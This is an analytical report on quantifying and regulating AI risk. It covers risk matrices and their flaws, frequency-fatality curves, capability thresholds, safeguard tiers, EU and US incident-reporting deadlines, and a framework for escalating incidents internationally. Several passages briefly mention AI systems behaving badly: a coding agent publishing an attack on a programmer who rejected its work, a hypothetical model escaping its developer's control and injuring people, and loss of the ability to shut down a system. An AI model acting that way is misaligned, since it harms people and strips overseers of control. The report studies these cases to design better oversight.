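Unlike a database of past incidents, a regulator choosing which future harms to prevent needs probabilities, because no budget covers everything that could go wrong. The EU AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) describe three possible meanings of that word. A regulator could calculate expected harm, weigh the risk against the system's purpose and the cost of regulating it, or grade severity first and estimate probabilities only for systems that could do enough damage. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies the second approach, with severity assessed first.

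Whether a regulator considers severity or likelihood first affects which systems it studies. Suppose it has 200 systems to assess and time to study 20. If it starts with the worst possible harms, it will study a model that might help someone start a pandemic and skip a chatbot that often gives slightly wrong tax advice. It will study the chatbot if it starts with the most likely harms, but it may never ask how bad the pandemic would be.

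### Building a risk matrix

A risk matrix is the usual way to combine severity and likelihood. It is a table with severity on one axis, likelihood on the other, and a risk level in each cell. The matrix below uses the death counts from the illustrative five-level scale and omits level 1, in which nobody dies. The probabilities cover all uses of the system over one year.

| Probability in a year | 2. Serious (1 to 49 deaths) | 3. Major (50 to 4,999) | 4. Extreme (5,000 to 999,999) | 5. Global (1 million or more) |
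|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. 1 in 10 or more | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| B. 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| C. 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| D. Under 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

In the top three rows, the risk level depends on the lowest number of deaths in the cell multiplied by the lowest probability. A result below 0.01 expected deaths is low, 0.01 to 1 is medium, 1 to 100 is high, and 100 or more is very high. Row D has no lowest probability, so its levels are a policy choice. In that row, a global harm stays at medium however unlikely it is. In the US military's grid, a catastrophic hazard is also rated at least medium unless engineers eliminate it.

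The frequent accident and the rare catastrophe from the first section each cause one expected death a year, and both are rated medium. A regulator can distinguish them by publishing the cell along with the risk level. "2A, medium" is a likely accident with a few deaths, and "5D, medium" is a very unlikely disaster with at least a million deaths.

The open-ended top level is a weakness. A 1 in 200,000 chance of human extinction would also be rated "5D, medium", although it amounts to about 40,000 expected deaths a year. This is another reason to record the estimated death toll beside any level 5 rating.

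### A larger matrix made for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* pairs its six Harm Severity Levels with nine likelihood levels, numbered 0 to 8. Everyday examples help assessors choose a likelihood. Rolling a six is level 8, a natural pregnancy that produces triplets is level 5, and an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hitting Earth in a given year is level 1. Assessors then look up a risk level from 0 to 9:

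| Likelihood level and lowest probability | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8: 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7: 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6: 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5: 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4: 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3: 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2: 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
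| 1: 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0: 1 in a trillion or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risk levels follow expected deaths fairly closely. Multiplying the lowest number of deaths by the lowest probability in each cell gives these ranges for the upper levels:

| Risk level | Expected deaths, at the lower bounds |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 to 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 to 4 |
| 6 | 5 to 350 |
| 7 | 70 to 5,000 |
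| 8 | 4,000 to 500,000 |
| 9 | 350,000 to 50 million |

The combined score alone doesn't show how severe a harm would be. At least 700 deaths with a probability of 1 in 100 and at least 500 million deaths with a probability of 1 in 100 million both score 6. Their expected deaths are similar, at 7 and 5, but their severity levels are three apart. According to the scale's examples, the first is comparable to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the second to a third world war.

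The ranges also overlap, so some pairs of risks are ranked in the wrong order. For example, a 1 in 10 chance of 700 deaths (70 expected deaths) scores 7, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths (350 expected deaths) scores only 6.

The likelihood scale also has a gap between levels 0 and 1, since neither covers odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. If an assessor rounded a 1 in a billion chance of 500 million deaths down to likelihood level 0, its risk level would be 0, even though a risk with the same expected deaths (0.5) would normally be rated about 5.

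Assessors have to agree on which event the probability describes before they choose a row. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a year, and each has a 1 in 50 million chance of leading to a death. For one conversation, the likelihood level is 1 and the risk level is 0. The chance of at least one death during the year is almost 100%, which makes the risk level 4. If the assessors treat the year's deaths as one harm, the chance of 20 or more is about 53%, and the risk level is 5. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies could pick whichever definition suits them. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the period and counting all uses together.

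Splitting scenarios has a similar effect. The framework's summary reports the highest risk level of any scenario, so an assessor who split one scenario into ten, each a tenth as likely, would usually lower the system's level without making anyone safer. US rules for rocket launches once had this kind of structure, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). They set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

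The framework's workbook also includes a table of how many scenarios fall in each cell. That table is more useful to publish than the highest score, because it shows both severity and likelihood.

### Why multiplying ranks goes wrong

Many organisations skip the lookup table, number both axes from 1 to 5 and multiply. A harm at severity 5 and likelihood 1 then gets the same score as one at severity 1 and likelihood 5. With the death bands above and tenfold likelihood steps, the first harm is 3.5 million times as severe and only 10,000 times less likely, so it has 350 times the expected deaths. In the framework's own table, the first has a risk level of 4 and the second a risk level of 2.

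Multiplying the ranks is still misleading if the severity steps are tenfold too. Severity 3 with likelihood 3 would then have the same expected harm as severity 5 with likelihood 1, but the scores would be 9 and 5. Adding the ranks gives 6 in both cases, because adding ranks on tenfold scales is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. If the steps are uneven, neither the sum nor the product is reliable, and it is better to multiply the estimated deaths by the estimated probability.

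### Cox's objections and the replies

The best-known case against matrices, including those based on the US military standard, is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that each cell covers a wide range of expected harm. In the illustrative matrix, cell 3B runs from 0.05 expected deaths to nearly 500.

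A matrix can also rank the smaller of two risks higher. A 9% chance of 4,000 deaths is rated 3B, or medium, while an 11% chance of 60 deaths is rated 3A, or high. The medium risk has more than 50 times as many expected deaths.

Cox's most striking result is that a matrix can do worse than chance when the likelier harms are also the milder ones. Suppose a company calls a risk high if its probability is above 50% and its cost is above $500,000, medium if only one of these is true, and low if neither is. It has four risks:

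| Probability | Cost | Rating | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $50,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
| 60% | $150,000 | Medium | $90,000 |
| 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| 30% | $450,000 | Low | $135,000 |

Both medium risks have a lower expected loss than either low risk, so a manager who dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than one who chose at random. AI risks often follow this pattern, since small errors are common and disasters are rare.

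Cox also pointed out that people choose the ratings by judgment, so two users can rate the same risk in opposite ways. He added that a matrix is a poor guide to spending because it doesn't show what a safeguard costs or how much risk it removes.

Cox identified conditions under which a matrix is at least roughly right, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for non-specialists. One modest requirement is that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one. A matrix fails this if a top cell shares an edge with a bottom cell, because a risk in the bottom cell can then be larger than one in the top cell. The illustrative matrix meets the requirement, because its very high risks all have at least 500 expected deaths and its low risks have at most about 10.

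Defenders answer that matrices do more than rank risks. The risk practitioner Talbot (2018) says they focus decision-makers on the biggest risks and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings but says the critics studied matrices in isolation from how people use them, like testing a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory without looking at how patients take it.

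This defence of a matrix is fair in a workshop, where the people who chose a rating can explain it. It is weaker when a published level determines what a company must do, because outsiders see only the level. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing ranks with numerical ranges and probability distributions. A matrix with numbers on both axes partly follows this recommendation, and anyone can check its cells.

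### Curves of frequency against deaths

Regulators of dangerous industries often use a curve instead of cells. The frequency-fatality (F-N) curve is a version of the one Kaplan and Garrick used to describe risk. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people.

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 1,000. On a chart of the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a given number of people, the plant's curve starts at about 1 in 1,000, drops to 1 in 100,000 just after 10 deaths, and ends at 1,000 deaths. The regulator draws a limit on the same chart. The plant fails if any part of its curve is above the limit, so a low chance of small accidents can't make up for too high a chance of a large one.

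The slope of the limit shows how the regulator compares large accidents with small ones. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, accidents at the limit all have the same expected deaths. Some regulators make it fall faster. The Dutch nuclear limit, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, is 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths and falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths:

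| Deaths in one accident | Limit with a tenfold fall | Limit under the Dutch rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 quadrillion |

Under the Dutch rule, a death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts 100 times as much as one in an accident that kills 10. Some extra weight is reasonable because a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and leave nobody to rebuild, and because estimates for rare events are less trustworthy. The objection is that a regulator with a fixed budget will save fewer people on average if it pays more to prevent a death in a large accident than in a small one.

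An AI developer couldn't demonstrate compliance with the limit in the bottom row, because no test could show that a model's yearly chance of killing a million people was below 1 in a quadrillion. A regulator that wants extra caution about such outcomes would do better to require specific safeguards than to set a limit nobody can check.

Regulators also disagree widely about where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, under a British standard for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, under a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels. A yearly probability of 1 in 10 million would be acceptable under the British standard but 100 times the Swiss threshold for unacceptable risk.

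### Paired limits and safety buffers

The earlier example from Caputo and colleagues works like two points on such a chart. The highest acceptable probability is somewhere between 85% and 95% for the insignificant harm, and between 1% and 5% for the serious one. If the tiers follow expected harm, the serious harm must be less than 95 times as bad as the insignificant one, wherever the cutoffs fall within those ranges. If each harm has its own limit instead, that restriction disappears, and a regulator can add a third limit for a disaster a million times worse without deciding how many small harms equal it.

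With separate limits, however, a system just below all three would pass, even if its total expected harm was greater than that of a system that failed by narrowly exceeding one.

Safety buffers account for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose the limit for serious harm is 3%, and the developer's estimate of 2% could be too low by a factor of three. The true figure could be 6%, so the system goes in the higher tier. To qualify for the lower tier, the developer would need either an estimate of 1% or less, or a better measurement that narrows the possible error in the 2% estimate to a factor of 1.5. Caputo and colleagues would make the buffers larger in higher tiers and require stronger evidence before shrinking them.

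### When nobody can estimate the probability

A buffer needs a starting estimate, but there may be no credible one for some of the gravest harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that there are no relevant historical data on losing control of an AI system. It also finds little research on how to measure the risks of the most advanced models, and warns that a numerical score can give a false sense of precision.

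The worst response to a lack of evidence is to treat the probability as zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this would reward companies for collecting less data. As a cautious alternative, they mention using the upper end of the plausible range, which rewards collecting more. A developer that has checked 10,000 representative conversations and found no serious harm can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300. After 10 million such conversations, that limit would fall to about 1 in 3.3 million. This method helps with harms that could show up in any conversation, but hardly at all with a single planned attack.

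Two AI models could both conceivably help someone create a virus that kills 5 million people, even if one gives expert laboratory help and the other only repeats a textbook. A regulator that required safeguards based on severity alone would have to treat them the same.

Using probability bands doesn't require an exact estimate. Suppose experts can agree only that the yearly probability is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths could then be anywhere from 5 to 5,000 a year. On the framework's table, that thousandfold range covers only risk levels 5 and 6. If strict safeguards begin at level 5, the experts don't need to agree any further. If they begin at level 6, the experts only have to decide whether the probability is above 1 in 100,000. Under the framework, if team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest estimate.

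Bands can still make a guess look more reliable than it is. Experts who have never seen such an attack may all rely on the same few papers, so their agreement would be weak evidence of the real probability.

A capability threshold replaces the question with one that testers can answer, such as whether the model helps novices complete difficult laboratory steps. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be, to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which model abilities would raise the risk above that level, and base its decisions mainly on tests of those abilities.

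For example, suppose a government decides that AI may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. If 20 groups each attempt one such attack a year, a model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 2 million. If 200 groups try, the limit falls to 1 in 20 million. Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed than AI companies to estimate what malicious groups can do. Even if the number of groups were well known, someone would still have to judge how a laboratory test result bears on such small probabilities.

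Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds let people compare different dangers in the same unit and stop a company from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results. They also accept that risk estimates for AI are unreliable, that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that setting one requires hard moral choices. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not settle them, at least until the estimates improve.

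Later work has supported that caution. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers, partly because it attached no probabilities to specific risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to convert companies' capability thresholds into expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the harm each would do. It did this for cyberattacks using its own illustrative inputs, but found the evidence on biological attacks too limited to support a number.

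For a harm like the virus, severity is therefore the best guide to which models to test, and a capability threshold is the best trigger for safeguards. Probability bands help check whether the threshold is far too strict or far too lax. Assessors should record the severity level and the test result, with the likelihood as a wide band or as "unknown". An assessor who has to fill in a single risk level should not enter "low" just because nobody could estimate the probability.

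## What each level should trigger

A severity level is useful only if people act differently because of it. Before release, a model's tier can determine which safeguards its developer must build. After an incident, the level of harm can determine whom the company must notify and how quickly. Current reporting laws mostly use other criteria, such as the type of incident or whether people are still in danger.

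### Choosing safeguards before release

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways of attaching safeguards to risk tiers. Under a "risk budget", society sets the highest acceptable risk, and each developer chooses the safeguards that bring its system below that limit. Under the alternative, a regulator fixes the safeguards for each tier, whatever they cost.

Suppose the limit is one expected death a year and a model without safeguards would cause four. A filter costing $500,000 would halve the risk, identity checks costing $1 million would halve it again, and human monitoring costing $2 million would remove 60% of the remaining risk. A company that only had to meet the limit would buy the filter and the identity checks for $1.5 million. A regulator with a fixed list of safeguards might require all three, which would cost $3.5 million and leave 0.4 expected deaths a year.

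As with an aircraft's backups, the cheaper plan works only if the two safeguards fail independently. Otherwise the expected toll could be well above one. The company saves $2 million by not checking whether they do, which is a good reason for the outside audits that Caputo and colleagues suggest. They expect a budget to encourage innovation, because a company that invents a cheaper safeguard can release its models more easily. But they think fixed safeguards may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. Their example of a safeguard worth requiring at any cost is security against theft of a model's weights.

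A budget suits frequent, measurable harms such as wrong medical advice, because the developer can count errors before and after adding a safeguard. Fixed safeguards suit the most severe harms, for which nobody has a credible starting estimate. A fixed list goes out of date, though, so a regulator should let developers replace a listed safeguard with another if they can show that the new one works at least as well.

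Some safeguards have to start long before release, because a thief can copy a model's weights during training. Caputo and colleagues would therefore assign a provisional tier before training begins, based on a forecast of the model's abilities. They would also let some safeguards move a system into a lower tier. But if a filter moves a model into a tier that doesn't require strong security, someone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter. The required security should depend on the tier the model would be in without its safeguards.

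### Reporting deadlines after an incident

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets deadlines for providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but an amendment of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The voluntary Code of Practice sets similar deadlines for the most capable general-purpose models, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them. Gluck compares the two state laws.

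| Rule | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" |
| EU Code of Practice | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
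| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours, on the same condition |

Article 73 requires the reporting period to reflect severity, but its fixed limits do so only loosely. A provider has ten days to report a death and two days to report a power cut that injures nobody, if the disruption is serious and irreversible. The ten-day limit is the same for one death as for 5,000. These limits are maximums, and the provider must report as soon as it establishes a probable link between its system and the harm or, after a death, as soon as it suspects a link. Providers can send an incomplete report first, which makes short deadlines easier to meet.

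In California and New York, the 24-hour reporting deadline depends on what harm may happen next. If a model's cyberattack kills 60 people and the danger is over, a California developer has 15 days to report it. If a model has escaped its developer's control, injured one person and may soon injure another, the developer has 24 hours. This makes sense because a fast report helps most when someone can still prevent harm. But 15 days is a long time for officials to rely on the news for information about an attack that killed 60 people.

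New York's reporting deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion.

Deadlines don't help if nobody is sure which events count. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says the AI Act may not have required the report OpenAI filed. But Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable, though future incidents may not be. In October, Euronews (2026) published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, and in November Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The known harm at Hugging Face was only level 1 on the illustrative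 scale, so a reporting duty based on harm alone would not have covered an event that regulators clearly needed to know about.

### Eight questions about an incident

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide when an incident needs help from other countries. They selected eight criteria from 27 candidates, drawing on AI laws and on rules from other industries. An assessor asks eight questions in order, then escalates the incident (mobilizing an international response), sends an alert (sharing information or offering support), or discards the incident.

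1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? If not, the assessor discards it. If the evidence is weak, the assessor keeps it provisionally and looks for more.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no domain, not even the military.
3. Has a model given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Has the developer lost its confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system? Any "yes" means escalation, even if there is no known harm.
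4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor grades their combined harm.
5. Does the harm fit one of ten categories from MIT, and has it reached level 4 or 5 in any of them? If it has, the assessor escalates.
6. Is the harm crossing borders? Confirmed harm in two countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading abroad, if it is irreversible or if stopping it requires action in another country. Other harm spreading abroad means an alert.
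7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, the assessor escalates.
8. Was there a near miss that would have reached level 4, caused by a fault that other systems could share? If so, the assessor sends an alert.

The level 4 threshold for an international response is high. If assessors use the expert survey's anchors, an accident that kills 90 people in one country is only level 3. That is reasonable, because most countries can handle such an accident themselves. But the sixth question has no minimum severity. If a chatbot's mistake costs one person in France €50 and another in Germany €50, assessors should escalate it under the rules as written, because the harm is confirmed in two countries. Requiring at least level 3 for the combined harm would fix this.

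To judge whether harm is permanent, the assessor considers four stages of recovery: stopping the process, regaining control of the system, restoring the model and its data, and restoring society. For each stage, the assessor estimates the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. If propaganda gets into a model's training data, for example, the developer can block the source within hours, but removing its influence may require retraining the model, and public trust may not return for years. While the facts are uncertain, the assessor uses the highest value the evidence allows. This reduces the chance of closing a case too early but makes false alarms more likely.

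### What happened with ten real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten documented incidents, along with invented variations. Five of the incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | 5 |
| Grok generated sexual deepfakes of real people | Escalate | 6 |
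| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | 8 |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | 6 |
| A coding agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | 8 |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed use of AI | Discard | 1 |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | 2 |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | 1 |
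| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated content | Escalate | 5 |
| A linked Russian network planted propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate | 5 |

Three of these outcomes don't follow from the published criteria. The test discarded the military case because it was military, but the framework excludes no domain, and the team had estimated the case at level 5. The ricin case should have stayed open, because the first question keeps incidents whose link to AI is uncertain. The coding agent's attack on the programmer led to an alert because similar behaviour could do far more damage at scale, but the eighth question covers severe harm that someone narrowly averted. Nobody averted this attack, and it rated only 2 or 3. Applying the rules as written would give six escalations, one alert, two discards and one open case.

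The deepfakes and the psychological harm are the most informative cases because, according to the paper's discussion, neither reached level 4 in any category. Both scored level 3 in several, but the framework has no way to add harms across categories, so a case with several 3s is still rated level 3. None of the ten categories covers psychological harm, though MIT's tracker now has a category for it.

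Gomez and colleagues give conflicting accounts of why the two cases were escalated after all. In one passage, they say the severity gate caught the deepfakes once the assessors combined them. In another, they say spread across borders decided both cases. Their detailed results put the combined deepfakes at level 3 and the combined psychological harm at level 4, which should have been enough by itself to trigger escalation.

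Grouping seems to have helped mainly by showing how far the harm had spread. One fake image of one person is a local matter, but together the images had led to investigations in twelve jurisdictions. The evidence was weaker for psychological harm, because most confirmed cases were in the United States and the team inferred the wider spread from people's use of the same chatbots worldwide.

If a national regulator copied the framework and all the victims lived in one country, the questions about borders couldn't make either case qualify. The regulator would therefore need a way to add up harms across categories, or a lower threshold.

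Ten hand-picked cases can show that a rule has a fault, since one clear failure is enough, but not how often it fails. The team picked the cases to cover different kinds of danger and find weak points. The cases also aren't fully separate, because the propaganda case is part of the influence campaign. The same people wrote the criteria and applied them. Most importantly, none of the three discarded cases was discarded for being mild, so the test provides almost no evidence about false alarms. A better test would give independent assessors a few hundred ordinary incidents and compare their decisions.

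### Four faults in current rules

The long version of the paper highlights three faults in how laws trigger reports. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary on the forum LessWrong, highlights the same three. The shorter version, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adds a fourth, about continuing harm, which the long version presents as a separate finding. Both versions have the same ten outcomes, so they differ only in emphasis.

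Some triggers wait for confirmed harm. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to injury or death, which the developer may never find out. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. The second condition concerns likelihood, so these triggers depend on risk as well as severity. The Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting theft of weights is already a trigger of this kind.

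The team uses the Canadian school shooting to illustrate the fault. OpenAI had closed the user's account over violent activity but did not consider the threat credible and imminent enough to report. The proposed framework also excludes this case, however, because the AI system didn't cause the shooting. Duties to warn about dangerous users would need a separate rule.

SB 53's catastrophic threshold applies to a "single incident", so it can miss harm that builds up across several incidents. The proposed remedy is to group incidents that share a technical cause within about 30 days, involve a similar use or group of users within 60 days, or show the same behaviour in different models within 90 days. A single developer can usually check only for shared technical causes, because the other patterns may involve rivals' products.

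The framework's time windows are a weakness. Investigators linked parts of the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, when the windows would have closed, and the framework has no way to reopen a closed window. EU banks have a six-month window for repeated outages. A longer window for AI would catch more campaigns, but it would also group more unrelated errors.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Staff who discover a fault on a Friday night can't settle that legal question by Monday. Gomez and colleagues want measurable thresholds agreed in advance as substitutes. For a recruitment tool, one might be a set gap between the rejection rates of equally qualified men and women. Staff would know to file a report when the gap reached that size, even though it wouldn't prove discrimination.

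Triggers designed for a single event don't suit continuing harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would show these signs without a chatbot, so the figure is not a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. It also provides no start date from which to measure a deadline. If the figure triggers an escalation every week, officials will soon ignore it, and if it never does, they won't notice when things get worse.

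Gomez and colleagues suggest tolerance limits, like those banks use for fraud. A company would measure the usual rate of a harm and report an abnormal rise. The limit should cover the number of people affected as well as the rate. If the rate stayed at 0.07%, doubling the number of users would add another 560,000 people to the total. The baseline for comparison should also stay fixed. If a company had to report only a rise of 20% over the previous year, the rate could grow by 15% every year and double in five years without being reported.

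Companies can't yet share one limit because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure counts users in a week, while an Anthropic study counted conversations and found that fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Until there is a common measure, each company in effect decides for itself how much of this harm is normal.

### Too many reports, and levels that are too low

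All these remedies would produce more reports, which is worthwhile for the three immediate triggers. If they led to 30 reports a year and 27 proved harmless, a small office could check them all, and stopping one serious theft could justify the work. Grouping is riskier because if every model that invents facts belongs to one pattern, a regulator could receive 30,000 reports and overlook the three that matter. Companies should therefore file individual reports only for severe or urgent events, and can send the rest as monthly totals.

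A company will want to choose a low severity level if a high one brings investigators and bad publicity. Fines may not outweigh that incentive. According to Gluck, SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, since the law counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. New York allows $3 million for repeat violations.

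The simplest protection is to have companies report facts and let the regulator assign the level. California's form must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The form would be more useful if it also included the number of victims, the financial loss and which safeguards failed. Regulators could promise not to punish companies for near misses they report, because companies that fear punishment may stop looking for near misses. The promise shouldn't cover incidents that harmed someone, or a careless company could avoid punishment by reporting first.

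Deadlines could then reflect both severity and urgency. For the imagined regulator with the five-level scale, they might look like this, with the shorter deadline applying whenever the two columns differ:

| Level | For harm already done | For harm that could still follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monthly total | Monthly total |
| 2 | 10 days | 24 hours |
| 3 | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 or 5 | 24 hours | Immediately |

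The harm done at Hugging Face was level 1, and on that basis the break-in would have gone into a monthly total. But until someone ruled out tampered software packages, the break-in could credibly have led to level 3 harm. OpenAI would therefore have had 24 hours to report it after learning that its agents were responsible.
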